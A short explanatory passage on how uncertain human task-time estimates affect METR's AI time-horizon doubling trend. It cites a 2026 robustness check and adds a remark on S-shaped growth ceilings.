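The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain, especially for tasks that nobody in the tests completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

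Even a perfectly measured doubling time wouldn't show how far away a ceiling is. If horizons follow an S-shaped curve and double every 3.6 months, a ceiling ten times higher would postpone the slowdown by only a year.
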